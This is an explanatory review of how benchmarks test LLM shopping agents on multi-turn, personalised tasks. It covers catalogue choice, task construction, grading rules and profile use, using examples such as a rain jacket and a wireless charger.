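# Evaluating LLM shopping agents on multi-turn, personalised tasks

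## What a shopping agent does and what a test of one measures

A shopping agent is a large language model that uses software tools to search a product catalogue, talks with a shopper in ordinary language, and then recommends or buys a product. The tools are commands the model can issue to other programs, for example to run a search, open a product page or fetch the customer's stored details. Some agents belong to a single retailer, while others, called horizontal agents, work across many shops on the customer's behalf.

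The best-known retailer's agent is Amazon's Alexa for Shopping. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that more than 400 million customers used it in the year to October 2026 (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'*). In 2025, when the assistant was called Rufus, Amazon put the figure at 250 million, but that count covered only part of the year. Horizontal agents are newer and have fewer users. Meta released one, Muse, in early September 2026, and by late October more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up. Over a quarter of its users shop with it, and their average purchase is more than $200. In Jassy's view, few customers yet buy through outside agents.

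All these numbers come from companies with a product to promote, which presumably count anyone who has asked a single question as a user. The numbers are therefore better evidence of how many people have tried the agents than of how many rely on them. The agents can also act for customers. Alexa for Shopping can now manage subscriptions and change delivery instructions, two of the more than 100 functions that Walk-Morris (2026) described in *Amazon adds over 100 Alexa for Shopping functions*. Jassy also argued that it has an advantage over outside agents because it already has a customer's purchase history, address and payment details, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*. If an agent with that much access misunderstands a request, it can charge the customer's card and send the wrong item.

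### One episode, from request to recommendation

An episode is one test run, from the shopper's first message to the agent's final recommendation or purchase. In an invented example, a woman asks a shop's agent for a waterproof rain jacket under $80. Her user profile, which stores information such as sizes, preferences and past purchases, lists size M and a liking for hoods. The jacket must also be navy, packable, and sold by the brand itself or a seller the brand has authorised, but she will mention these three requirements only if the agent asks.

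| Requirement | Where the agent can learn it | Hard or soft |
|---|---|---|
| Waterproof | Her first message | Hard |
| Under $80 | Her first message | Hard |
| Size M | User profile | Hard |
| Hood | User profile | Soft |
| Navy | Her answer, if the agent asks | Soft |
| Packable | Her answer, if the agent asks | Hard |
| Brand or authorised seller | Her answer, if the agent asks | Hard |

A competent agent might start by reading the profile and searching for hooded waterproof jackets, which returns several hundred results. It then asks which colour she would like, whether the jacket needs to fold away into a bag, and whether she minds who sells it. It searches again using her answers and opens three product pages. The first jacket is only water-resistant, so it would not keep her dry in steady rain. The second meets every other requirement, but it costs $69 in grey and $84 in navy, and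 the navy one is over her budget. The third is waterproof, has a hood, folds into its own pocket, costs $76 in navy in size M, and ships from the brand's own store. The agent recommends the third or, if it has permission, orders it.

That episode has two turns and seven steps. A turn is one exchange of messages between shopper and agent: her request and the agent's question make one, her answer and the recommendation make the other. A step is one tool call, here the profile lookup, two searches, three product pages and the final submission. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ShopSimulator*, draw the same line when they reserve "multi-turn" for dealings with the user and "multi-step" for dealings with the shop's software. The two counts can come apart completely. An agent may run forty searches inside a single turn, or chat for ten turns without opening a product page, and the costs fall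 in different places, since extra steps take computing time while extra turns take the shopper's patience. Benchmarks therefore often cap them separately. (Some also treat a question to the shopper as a tool call, which would make it eight steps here.)

The last column of the table matters just as much for a test. A hard constraint is a requirement that the shopper will not trade off. A jacket in size S is no use to her, even if it is navy, hooded, packable and $50. A soft preference may give way to other requirements. If no hooded jacket under $80 keeps out rain, a sensible agent offers one without a hood that does, and mentions the compromise. The shopper's words often leave it unclear whether a requirement is hard or soft. "Navy" could be a wish or a school uniform rule. In the jacket example, as in most benchmarks, the task's author classifies the requirements in advance. *RealWorldShop*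 (Yang, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from researchers at the Chinese retailer JD.com, Sichuan University and the National University of Singapore, adds a third class of "negotiable" requirements, and downgrades a constraint to soft or negotiable when the catalogue offers no support for it.

### Three skills, and how a good reply can hide their absence

To turn the episode into a test, a test designer writes down all seven requirements beforehand and replaces the woman with a simulated shopper, a program that plays the customer from a script or using another language model. The agent starts with two of the requirements. Whether it finds a suitable jacket depends on how well it uses the profile, asks questions, and checks each requirement against the product data.

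Suppose that the agent replies to her first message immediately, recommending a light, fully waterproof jacket with a hood, in olive, for $74, with hundreds of good reviews from walkers. The reply is on topic, names a price under the limit and gives a reason to buy, but it has faults that a grader can't detect from the reply alone. The agent read the profile, since it chose a jacket with a hood, but didn't apply all of it, because $74 is the price in size S and size M costs $83. It asked no questions, so it chose olive without knowing which colour she wanted, and it didn't learn that she cares about packing and about the seller. It also took "fully waterproof" from the seller's title, although the specification says "water-resistant". To find these faults, a grader needs to compare the reply with the profile, the hidden requirements and the product record.

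An agent can also overuse each skill. If it treats the shopper's liking for hoods as a hard constraint, it will reject the best jacket in the shop for not having one. If it applies her size M to a present for her brother, it is using her profile where it doesn't apply. Asking for her size wastes a turn, because it is already on file. An agent can also check a constraint correctly and then fail to act on it, for example by confirming that the jacket comes in navy and then putting the grey one in the basket.

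An agent can also recommend the right product by luck. If the first search had happened to put a navy, packable jacket from the brand's own store at the top, an agent that asked nothing would have recommended it. A test that checks only the product would give this agent the same mark as an agent that found out what the shopper needed, even though the lucky agent may well fail the next shopper. This is one reason several recent benchmarks also grade the agent's conduct, often with rubric items, which are single yes-or-no checks such as "asked about the seller before recommending".

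Published results suggest that good replies don't always lead to good outcomes. Yang and colleagues ran seven general-purpose models through full conversations with a simulated shopper and had an LLM judge, a language model used as a grader, score them from 0 to 2. Individual replies averaged 1.08 and whole sessions 0.80. GPT-5, the best of the seven, scored 1.45 for replies and 1.20 for sessions, and brought 71% of its sessions to a usable purchase decision, compared with a group average of 54%. The two scores cover different qualities. The reply score combines understanding of the need, accuracy of the recommendation and quality of the reasons given, while the session score combines clarification, tracking what the shopper has said, updating constraints, pacing and personalisation. The models averaged 1.37 on clarification, well above their reply score, but lower scores on the other four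 qualities brought the session average down. The comparison therefore shows that scores for single replies leave out much of what determines whether a shopper gets the right product, but not that any one ability declines over a conversation.

These models are well behind the ones on sale in December 2026, but newer models appear to have only partly solved the problem. *CARTBench* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 169 cases drawn from real shopping requests. In each case, the model received a dated conversation and a fixed set of product records and wrote one reply. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 95.9% of the checks on required behaviour and Claude Opus 5 passed 89.0%. On checks for high-quality advice, such as useful comparisons and conditional suggestions, they passed 29.6% and 39.8% respectively.

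The remaining failures on required behaviour closely resemble the olive jacket example. Across the ten models combined, 30.8% of these failures were claims about a product that the records did not support. Another 22.1% were unjustified assurances that a product suited this particular user, and 6.3% treated an unknown need as settled, as the agent did with the colour. An AI system helped sort the failures into these types. The share for unknown needs may be low partly because Dai and colleagues instructed every model to keep unknowns open, and because a model that writes a single reply has no later turn in which to act on a guess.

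Longer conversations seem to make shopping tasks harder for models. For *Shopping Reasoning Bench* (Fan, Min and colleagues, 2026), retail experts wrote 10,863 yes-or-no checks for 525 shopping tasks. Nine models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families passed between 57% and 77% of the checks, and on the multi-turn tasks their performance fell by 4 to 18 points as the conversation progressed.

### From one instruction to hidden requirements

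Most of these tests descend from *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022). The Princeton group copied 1.18 million products from Amazon into a simulated shop with a search engine, results pages and product pages. They then showed paid online workers a target product and had them write an instruction that would lead a shopping agent to it. The 12,087 instructions averaged about 16 words. One was for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, with puffy soles, for less than 90 dollars. The agent could search and click, and the episode ended when it pressed "Buy". A program then compared the purchase with the instruction on product type, attributes, options such as size and colour, and price. An episode counted as a success only if everything matched, but the purchase did not have to be the target product, since several products could fit the same instruction.

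The best agent of 2022 succeeded 29% of the time. A crude rule that searched for the exact text of the instruction and bought the first result succeeded just under 10% of the time. Yao and colleagues also recruited 13 people to do the shopping, and the best seven succeeded about 59% of the time. That figure is not an upper limit on human performance, since Yao and colleagues noticed that some workers lacked the patience the task requires.

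The agents trailed the human experts most in choosing options, by about 28 points. They found a suitable product but then failed to select the right size or colour. To confirm this, Yao and colleagues gave the choice to a program with access to the hidden answers, which tried every product in the search results with every combination of options. The program succeeded 85% of the time even with the raw instruction as its only search query, so a suitable product was usually in the results and the agents did not pick it. Agents were therefore already visibly weak at checking constraints in the first of these benchmarks.

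WebShop does not test the other two skills. Its version of the jacket task would be one sentence asking for a navy, packable, hooded, waterproof jacket in size M for under 80 dollars. It would omit the requirement about the seller, which WebShop's score does not cover. The agent has no profile to consult and nobody to question, so the test leaves out the work of finding out what the customer wants. Even without that work, the task was hard for agents in 2022.

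Later benchmarks restored that part piece by piece. ChatShop, from 2024, added dialogue but no personal information about the shopper. ShopSimulator included both, with a language model playing a customer whose first request is deliberately vague. *EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) is the closest published benchmark to the jacket example. The requirements of each of its tasks are split between the opening message, a profile the agent must fetch, and answers it gets only by asking. In RealWorldShop, shoppers change their minds halfway through, and the conversations in CARTBench include dates, so a model may have to notice that a birthday has already passed.

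Each addition made the tests more like real shopping and their scores harder to interpret. When a WebShop agent failed, it had either searched badly or chosen the wrong product. When an agent has to ask about a requirement, the result also depends on whoever answers. If a simulated shopper fails to answer a clear question, or reveals the requirement without being asked, the score changes even though the agent is the same.

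## Building the catalogue and the tasks

To run the rain-jacket episode as a test, a builder needs a shop that stocks at least one suitable jacket, a rule for which jackets count as correct, and a request with its hidden requirements. A mistake in any of these can look like a mistake by the agent. For example, the score drops if the navy jacket sold out last week, or if the grader accepts only one jacket when two are suitable.

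### A frozen catalogue or live shops

A frozen catalogue is a saved copy of product data, like the one in WebShop, that stays the same for every test run. *ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at JD.com, tests agents on baskets of several items that have to go together. Its frozen catalogue is larger than WebShop's, with 4.3 million products plus the goods of 5,171 takeaway and quick-delivery stores. With a frozen catalogue, two agents face the same products and prices even if they are tested months apart, and a program can recompute every total. But a saved copy leaves out much of real shopping. Li and colleagues say theirs does not cover changes in stock and price, availability at the shopper's address, payment or delivery, among other things.

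A frozen catalogue also goes out of date. EComAgentBench came out in June 2026 with Amazon data from 2023, and one of its tasks is to find a charger for a phone that went on sale in 2012. An old catalogue can still be used to test how well an agent matches products to requirements, but not whether it can find what is on sale today.

The alternative is to send the agent to real shops, as *AgenticShop* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2026) does with 350 tasks. Each task gives the agent a description of one shopper's tastes and habits. Some shoppers ask for a particular product, others ask only for a type of product such as headphones, and some make no request and expect suggestions. The agent searches the open web and returns links. A program then opens each link, takes screenshots of the whole page and extracts the price, reviews and other details. GPT-5-mini compares these with a checklist of about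 20 items for that shopper, and the score is the average share of items that the products satisfy. The screenshots matter because the price on the page may change by the next day.

Scores were low, with the best at about 38% when the request gave the exact product name and 21% when the shopper asked for nothing. The eight systems date from 2025 or earlier, and much of their trouble came from bad links rather than taste. Depending on the system, between 25% and 59% of the links were dead, invented, or led to something other than a product page. On requests with exact names, a web-browsing agent called Agent-E came last, at 19.8%. When Kim and colleagues counted only the cases in which every link worked, it came first, at 54.0%. Those cases may have been easier, but Agent-E's main problem still seems to have been giving working links, although the first ranking suggests that it is bad at choosing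 products.

An agent that invents a link is at fault, but on a live site the shop can also cause a failure. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) visited 555 merchants' sites with two programs that identified themselves as automated. Both programs failed to read the home page at 18.9% of all the sites and 29% of the retail sites. A page that opens may still lack the information the agent needs. One resort's rate page gave a nightly price but did not mention tax, so no agent could have worked out from it whether the stay fitted the budget. Sites are likely to restrict bots further, according to *TimeWarp* (2026), a study of how web agents cope when sites change.

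Live tasks also expire. *WebForge* (2026) cites a finding that 12% of a sample of tasks from Mind2Web, a collection of tasks on real websites, expired within a year. Testers then have to repair or drop tasks, and they do so differently. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) reports that the developers of one agent, Browser Use, excluded 55 tasks from the live benchmark WebVoyager as impossible, although many were only difficult. The developers of another agent, Skyvern, rewrote many of the benchmark's tasks and made them easier, so the two agents' scores are not comparable. The paper recommends formally removing expired tasks from a benchmark and recalculating every earlier score without them.

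Scores on simulated sites only partly carry over to real ones. In *WebChoreArena* (2025), which tests agents on tedious web chores, GPT-5 scored 48.3% on simulated sites and 31.4% on a set of 70 tasks using real sites. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.8% and 24.3%. The three models tested ranked in the same order on both, but the tasks were different, so the gap does not measure the effect of real sites alone.

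*ShopGym* (Savadikar, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, developed at the e-commerce software company Shopify, for turning a live shop into a working copy. AI agents browse the shop and write a specification of its menus, filters and page types. Other agents build a new shop from that specification and correct it until its pages work. The researchers put real product data into copies of three shops and gave GPT-5 corresponding tasks on the copies and the originals. It succeeded in 72.7% of runs on the originals and 72.4% on the copies.

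Yet 26.8% of the matched runs had different outcomes. Some of that is probably chance, since an agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, but some of it is not. GPT-5 found the returns policy in 66.7% of runs on the copies and only 44.4% on the originals, perhaps because the copies have shorter policy pages. The copies seem good enough for estimating an average score, but not for predicting whether an agent will complete a particular task in a particular shop. They are also cheap, at about $60 to generate a complete shop with invented products.

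A frozen catalogue is usually better for comparing models, or two versions of one agent, because the shop cannot change between runs. The catalogue can cover more than one shop. *WebMall* (2025), for example, confines agents to four fixed shops. A smaller live test can then show what the frozen copy misses, if the tester counts blocked pages, dead links and wrong products separately.

### One right product or any that fits

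The simplest way to grade an episode is to fix one target product and check whether the agent chose it. A program can do this by comparing two product numbers. But this method fails an agent that chooses a different product that is just as suitable.

Li and colleagues measured how often valid baskets differ from the one used to build the task. To make a task, a language model first finds a set of products that a shopper could order together. Models and programs then add coupons, a budget and a request to suit it. The original basket shows that the task has a solution, but graders check each agent's basket against the request, not against the original. Across 11 models, each with and without extended reasoning, 1,729 answers passed every check. Only 7.2% of them reproduced the original basket, and 33.1% had no product in common with it. A grader that accepted only the original would therefore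 have rejected most of the valid answers. That rejection rate would be lower for single products, since each extra item in a basket multiplies the possible combinations.

EComAgentBench accepts either the target product or any other that meets every requirement. The second option hardly matters, because 95.5% of the 1,838 correct answers were the target. The contrast with Li and colleagues' result probably comes more from the requests than from the grading rule, since few other products can match a request that repeats ten attributes of one product.

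Some builders draw up a list of right answers instead. Tou, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this in *ShoppingComp* for questions that agents had to answer by searching the live web. For one question about gaming mice, they collected 34 candidates, of which three met every requirement. They dropped questions with more than ten right answers. But nobody can check every product on the web, so a good choice may be missing from the list.

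The ByteDance team also had an LLM judge check each recommended product against the requirements, and the two methods ranked the models differently. Measured against the lists, GPT-5.2 had an F1 score of 17.8% and Gemini 3 Pro had 15.8%. F1 combines the share of an agent's recommendations that are on the list with the share of the list that it found. Gemini 3 Pro's products met 57.1% of the requirements on average, and GPT-5.2's met 52.1%. One reason for the different ranking is that GPT-5.2 found more of the listed products, which does not raise the second score. The second score matters more to a shopper who needs one jacket. Human experts did better than both models on both measures, with 30.0% and 68.2%.

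Accepting any product that fits has its own risk, because the task writer has to state every requirement and may miss one. If the jacket task doesn't specify that the shopper is an adult, a boy's jacket in size M will pass. The evaluation also has to check each product against each requirement, usually with an LLM judge, which makes mistakes too.

### Who writes the tasks

Writing tasks by hand is slow and expensive. Tou and colleagues employed 35 experts for over 1,000 hours and 15 annotators for over 3,000 hours to produce 145 tasks. That is about 28 hours per task, including work on questions later discarded. The resulting requests describe a purpose instead of a specification, such as a rice cooker for a family of three or four. They translated this into a capacity of around three litres. ShopSimulator also relied on human annotators.

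Real records show what people want, and both CARTBench and MMShopBench, a benchmark built on real shopping logs, use them. But a purchase record shows only what someone bought, not what else they would have accepted or how they would have answered a question. To fill these gaps, Kim and colleagues took Amazon customers who had written at least 100 reviews and had GPT-5-mini write a description, a request and a checklist for each customer from their purchases and reviews.

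To test the checklists, they showed GPT-5-mini two products that the same customer had rated, one high and one low, and asked which suited the customer better. It picked the higher-rated product 81% of the time with the checklist, compared with 54% when it saw only the request. However, the checklist may already have reflected those ratings, because it came from the same customer's history as the two products.

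Tasks that a model writes from scratch cost the least but have the most errors. Savadikar and colleagues found that models sometimes put a product in the wrong section of the shop or specified a colour for a gift card. Their program checks each task against the shop's data and sends faulty ones back for rewriting, at most twice, before a person steps in. For most shops, this removed every error that the program could detect.

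A model that writes a benchmark's tasks may have an advantage when tested on them, because it may find its own phrasing easier to interpret. GPT-5.5 wrote the requests and requirements for ComboShoppingBench and then had the highest success rate, 61.2%, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 52.9%. GPT-5.5 may simply be the better shopper, and writing the tasks did not guarantee success, since it managed only 14.4% with its extended reasoning switched off. Builders can remove the doubt by having models from several companies write the tasks.

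### How EComAgentBench builds a task

EComAgentBench is worth studying in detail because Du and colleagues at the online retailer Shopee automated nearly everything and published a complete example. They started with 3.7 million Amazon products and 21.4 million reviews. Each task begins with one product, and about ten of its features become the requirements. On average, six go into the opening message, two into the user profile and two into answers that the shopper gives only if the agent asks. For every requirement, a program records which product data to check and what value counts as correct.

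A language model writes the message, the profile and the answers only after the requirements are fixed, so its wording cannot change what counts as correct. If a model wrote the request first and the requirements afterwards, it might leave out a requirement or invent one that the product does not meet, and the error would become part of the answer key.

The shopper follows a fixed script. Each hidden answer has a list of trigger words, and if the agent's question contains one of them, the script gives that answer. Otherwise the shopper replies that they aren't sure and asks for a more specific question. The agent may take up to 100 steps and ask up to 10 questions, and it must end by recommending exactly one product. The agent searches with direct commands rather than a browser, so trouble with web pages does not affect the score.

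Du and colleagues then used programs to check that no hidden value appeared word for word in the opening message and that every hidden answer had its trigger words. They also checked that the target product met all the requirements together. They kept 662 of the 921 candidate tasks. Of the 259 rejects, 80 had an opening message that failed to express a requirement, 79 had requirements that did not agree with the catalogue, 49 revealed an answer and 42 contained a faulty exclusion, such as "not waterproof" used wrongly. The other nine were unnatural, contradictory or faulty in some other way. More than a quarter of the tasks were unusable even though a program had set the answers first, so anyone who generates tasks should plan for a similar loss. Adjusting the results for the types of task that were rejected changed no model's accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

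### The wireless-charger task

In the published example, a shopper wants a wireless charger. The task has twelve rubric items, and the agent must satisfy all of them or find the target product.

| Requirement | Where the agent can learn it |
|---|---|
| The title includes "Wireless Charger" | Opening message |
| Reviews confirm that it charges a phone standing up or lying down | Opening message |
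| Reviews confirm that the angle adjusts | Opening message |
| Compatible phone: Google LG Nexus4 | Opening message, copied from the catalogue |
| Operating system: 2-COIN | Opening message, copied from the catalogue |
| Special features: a fixed list of five | Opening message, copied from the catalogue |
| Mounting type: tabletop | Opening message, as resting flat on a desk |
| Connector: micro USB | Opening message, as an "older one-way trapezoidal cord connector" |
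| Compatible devices: smartphones | User profile |
| Colour: black | User profile |
| Average rating of at least 3.5 stars | Answer, if the agent asks |
| Connectivity: USB | Answer, if the agent asks |

The title is the easiest item, since almost any sensible search will return wireless chargers. The two items about reviews take much more work, because the agent has to find reviews that describe the charger in those terms. The phone, the operating system and the list of features are worded as they are in the catalogue, so an agent can search for them directly. The mounting type and the connector are implicit requirements, which the agent has to infer. For example, it has to work out that an old trapezoidal plug that fits only one way round is micro USB.

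Two of the four hidden requirements are easy to infer. A charger for a Nexus 4 is obviously for smartphones, and a charger with a micro USB connector obviously uses USB. The check for leaks missed both because it looks only for the exact value. The colour is also a problem, because the profile records black as a preference but the grader treats it as a hard constraint, like every other requirement in the benchmark.

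GPT-5.4 solved this task in 32 steps. It read the profile and then asked five questions. The first two were about the connector, the third about whether black was essential or only preferred, and the fourth about whether the shopper wanted a stand instead of a flat pad. None contained a trigger word, so they revealed nothing. The fifth was about whether reviews had to mention charging both upright and flat. The word "reviews" happened to be a trigger for the rating, so the shopper replied that the charger should have at least 3.5 stars.

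The agent then searched, opened several product pages and found one that matched the catalogue values, including 2-COIN. It checked the product's rating of 3.7 and searched its reviews for the two opinions. Long phrases returned nothing, but single words such as "vertically" returned matches. After looking at some alternatives, the agent recommended the right charger.

The shopper never told GPT-5.4 about USB connectivity, but the product had it anyway, so the agent passed that item as well. This is a milder case of the lucky success in the rain-jacket example, and it affects how to interpret the results.

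### What the models scored

Du and colleagues tested seven models, all older than the leading models available in December 2026. Accuracy is the share of tasks in which the model recommended the target product or another that met every requirement. The other columns show the share of rubric items the model satisfied, grouped by where the requirement appeared.

| Model | Accuracy | Opening message | Profile | Answers to questions |
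|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.1% | 80.6% | 72.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.0% | 88.1% | 69.8% | 70.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 46.4% | 79.9% | 63.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 39.6% | 85.7% | 58.6% | 64.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 36.6% | 83.5% | 57.3% | 59.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 31.6% | 82.1% | 56.6% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 19.5% | 68.8% | 43.1% | 45.4% |

Accuracy is much lower than the item scores because one miss fails the whole task. GPT-5.4 satisfied 81% of all items. If its misses had been spread at random, it would have passed all ten items of a typical task only about 12% of the time (0.81¹⁰). Its actual accuracy was far higher because its misses cluster. The target product satisfies every item, while a wrong product tends to fail several. Claude Opus 4.6 satisfied fewer items overall (76.6%) but solved more tasks. It finished only 84.6% of its episodes, compared with 99.4% for GPT-5.4,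 and an episode without a recommendation cannot satisfy any items.

Every model did worse on requirements from the profile and from answers than on those in the opening message. Almost all of the models read the profile, so they mainly had trouble using what it contains. But the gap may overstate the effect of hiding a requirement, because the columns cover different requirements and the opening message includes easy ones, such as the words "Wireless Charger" in the title. A cleaner test would put the same requirement in the message for some runs and in the profile for others.

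The last column does not measure how well a model asks questions, because finding the target from other clues automatically satisfies the items that the shopper would reveal only on request. Claude Opus 4.6 satisfied 68.6% of these items even though it seldom asked questions.

Difficulty depended most clearly on the number of implicit requirements. The seven models solved 51.8% of tasks on average when the opening message contained at most one, 36.1% when it contained two, and 27.2% when it contained three or more. Tasks with more requirements in total were not harder. Accuracy was 34.8% on tasks with eight or nine requirements and 43.4% on those with eleven or more. This is probably because a requirement in the catalogue's own words is also a search term, so adding one helps the agent find the product, whereas the agent has to interpret an implicit requirement first. These figures compare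 different tasks, so the ones with many implicit requirements may also be harder in other ways. Requirements that depended on the text of reviews were the hardest type.

### Weak points in the tasks

No charger has an operating system called "2-COIN". The value is presumably a seller's mistake in Amazon's data, and the program turned it into one of the shopper's requirements. It passed validation because the checks compare the task with the catalogue, which lists the same value. Du and colleagues kept such values on purpose so that a program could verify every item.

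This makes the task less realistic, since no customer would ask for 2-COIN. It may also make the task easier, because such an odd value almost identifies the product by itself. Du and colleagues checked 161 items by hand to audit the LLM judge and found four that relied on noisy or mislabelled data, such as a large Canon camera listed as "Compact". The sample was small and not random, but if its error rate were typical, about one task in five would contain a bad value. A person could read each opening message and reject any that a shopper could not plausibly have written, which would catch the worst of these values.

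The range of products is also narrow. Computers, phones and their accessories, cameras and general electronics account for 466 of the 662 tasks. Average accuracy ranged from 22.1% for cameras to 54.3% for office products, so a different mix of goods would have changed the overall score. The results are only weak evidence about clothing, including the rain jacket, because size, fit and style matter more for clothes than connectors do.

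The instructions to the agent are perhaps the most serious limitation for a test of hidden requirements. Du and colleagues told every model that the shopper's needs come from the message, the profile and the answers to questions, that it must consult all three, and that missing a single requirement would fail the whole task. Real shoppers do not give such warnings, so the benchmark can show how well an agent uses a profile once it knows that the profile matters, but not whether it would have consulted the profile without being told to. A builder could test this by running the same tasks without these instructions and comparing the scores.

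## Testing whether the agent uses what it knows about the shopper

Du and colleagues' EComAgentBench results suggest that an agent can read a shopper's profile and still fail to use it. A test has to check both that a relevant stored fact changes which product the agent chooses and that the agent ignores facts that are irrelevant to the purchase.

### Three places to put personal information

A builder can put the shopper's profile in the agent's prompt, let the agent look it up with a tool, or scatter the same facts through old conversations. This choice determines how much work the agent must do before it can apply a fact.

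When the profile is in the prompt, the agent always has access to the fact that the woman buying the rain jacket wears size M. If it orders a size S, it overlooked that fact or gave it too little weight. This makes failures easy to interpret, but the setup is not very realistic. A real customer's account may hold years of orders, and whoever condensed them into one page has already done much of the work of finding the relevant facts.

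If the agent has to call a tool to see the shopper's profile, the test can also show whether it checks the profile without being told to. EComAgentBench couldn't show this because its instructions told the agent to check. It helps to log when the agent opens the profile, because an agent that opens it after choosing a product probably won't use it.

An agent given old conversations and browsing records also has to find the relevant passage and work out what it implies about the shopper. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) covers 56 users with more than 2,000 preferences, such as avoiding spicy food because of a stomach condition. The agent isn't shown these preferences and has to infer them from histories that also contain irrelevant, ambiguous and misleading interactions.

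*APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 5,648 real shopping sessions from a content platform where people watch videos and also buy things. For each session, a model receives one of the shopper's searches and up to 60 days of their history, with 187 interactions on average. It then ranks the products that the shopper viewed before buying one. The search is either an early, vague one, such as "campus ootd" (outfit of the day), or the last and most specific one, such as "oversized long-sleeve". With the specific search, the models clearly beat a conventional recommendation system trained for the job. With the vague search and closely similar products, they only matched it, and the researchers attribute this mainly to poor use of the history.

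Some of that gap may not reflect a weakness in the models. People learn what they want by browsing, so a shopper's last search may be for something they didn't want half an hour earlier, which no history could reveal. The benchmark also counts only the product the shopper bought as correct.

### ShopSimulator: taking facts out of the request

ShopSimulator puts the shopper's profile in the agent's prompt. For each task, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba had annotators write a complete request for one target product from the Chinese marketplace Taobao. For the personalised version, a language model drafted a profile from the request and the product, and annotators revised it so that it would not fit the target too closely. Lasting facts, such as sizes and favourite brands, were removed from the request, leaving only details specific to this purchase. Without this removal, an agent could ignore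 the profile and still have every requirement.

In the published example, the full request is for genuine, cushioned, durable badminton shoes in blue and white, in a wide size 40, for up to 550 yuan. The personalised request is only for badminton shoes, preferably white and blue. The shopper's profile includes their shoe size, a strong liking for Yonex and Asics, and a preference for cushioning, along with irrelevant details such as their usual payment method.

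The profile also lists the shopper's two latest searches, "Cushioned wear-resistant badminton-specific shoes" and "Authentic YONEX wide-last sports shoes", which together contain most of the words in the target's title. In the sample episode that Wang and colleagues printed, the agent quotes both before making its first search. An agent could find the right shoes by reusing those words, without weighing any of the shopper's preferences. This is only one profile, and others may reveal less about the target. A builder can check for such leaks by entering each profile's recent searches into the shop's search engine and seeing how often the target ranks near the top.

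Each task is single-turn or multi-turn and comes with or without a profile, which gives four settings. In the single-turn settings, the agent gets one request and shops alone. In the multi-turn settings, the simulated shopper starts with a vague request and gives details when the agent asks. The table shows success rates for five of the 14 models, all from 2025, and the average for all 14.

| Model | Single-turn | Single-turn with profile | Multi-turn | Multi-turn with profile |
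|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40.8% | 36.4% | 29.3% | 24.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31.9% | 35.7% | 31.6% | 28.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.3% | 32.2% | 38.3% | 25.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.3% | 29.2% | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.7% | 24.0% | 3.7% | 14.4% |
| Average of 14 models | 27.1% | 27.5% | 22.4% | 22.1% |

Most models did worse on multi-turn tasks than on single-turn ones, and some of the small models did much worse, but the drop is less consistent than Wang and colleagues describe. GPT-5's score fell, but without a profile, Claude 4 Sonnet rose by eight points and DeepSeek-R1 by four, both on the same 1,459 tasks, so chance is an unlikely explanation. DeepSeek-V3.1 hardly changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reported score slipped from 29.2% to 29.1%, but the second figure is probably a misprint. The model averaged only 23.8% on a partial-credit score, which gives every success full marks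 and so should be at least as high as the success rate. With a profile, 13 of the 14 models did worse on multi-turn tasks.

A conversation can also help the agent. The simulated shopper is instructed to refuse a purchase until the agent has learned every detail, and to explain each refusal. In one published conversation, the agent offers three wrong pairs of shoes, and the shopper corrects it each time and finally names the exact model. An agent in the single-turn setting gets no such corrections, which may be why Claude 4 Sonnet did better when it could talk to a shopper.

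The effect of the profile is harder to determine. On average it made almost no difference, and in the single-turn settings eight models scored higher with it and six scored lower. This would mean that agents use a fact in the profile about as well as a fact in the request only if the tasks were otherwise identical, but the 1,343 personalised test tasks are a different set from the 1,459 others. In 38% of the personalised tasks, the profile also carries less than a fifth of the information about the shopper's preferences, and in only 14% does it carry 60% or more. ShopSimulator has no setting in which the agent gets the shortened request without the profile, so we can't tell how many of the successes depended on the profile.

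A profile might do harm if the agent relies on it instead of asking the shopper questions, as Claude 4 Sonnet may have done. In conversation without a profile, it took an average of 26.7 actions per task, including questions to the shopper. With a profile it took 13.6, and its success rate fell by 13 points. However, GPT-4.1 also halved its actions, from 24.3 to 11.4, and its success rate stayed at about 23%.

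### Under-use and over-use

To see how agents misuse profiles, Wang and colleagues examined Claude 4 Sonnet's failures on single-turn tasks with a profile. They drew up a list of error types by hand from a few tasks and had GPT-5 sort the rest. Of the profile errors, 55.8% were omissions, in which the agent ignored a known preference. Another 35.7% were over-interpretations, in which it turned a little information into a strict condition and ruled out good products. The remaining 8.8% confused what the shopper wanted now with the shopper's lasting tastes. (The shares add up to slightly more than 100%.)

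In the jacket example, ordering size S is an omission, and rejecting every jacket without a hood is an over-interpretation. If the woman asked for navy and the agent offered her a red jacket because she usually buys red, that would be the third kind of error.

Omissions and over-interpretations need different remedies, and a change that reduces one can increase the other. Wang and colleagues found this when they trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate successful runs by GPT-4.1. The share of its runs with an over-interpretation fell from 31.9% to 21.4%, but the share with an omission rose from 27.8% to 41.5%. Its success rate still rose from 17% to 31%, so a tester who looked only at that number would have missed the rise in omissions. A second stage of training, which rewarded the model for finding the right product, cut omissions to 8.2% and over-interpretations to 13.7%.

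Tests of memory in general-purpose assistants have often checked only for omissions. *OP-Bench* (2026) points out that an assistant can score well on such tests and still serve its users badly, because the tests don't penalise it for bringing up the past too often. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) includes tasks where the assistant should leave out personal information because it is irrelevant, repetitive, out of date or sensitive, or because the user has asked the assistant to forget it. In one example of a mistake, the assistant mentions the user's earlier interest in facial surgery when recommending a hotel. A shopping agent that did this might still book a suitable hotel, and a grader who checked only the booking would then give it full marks.

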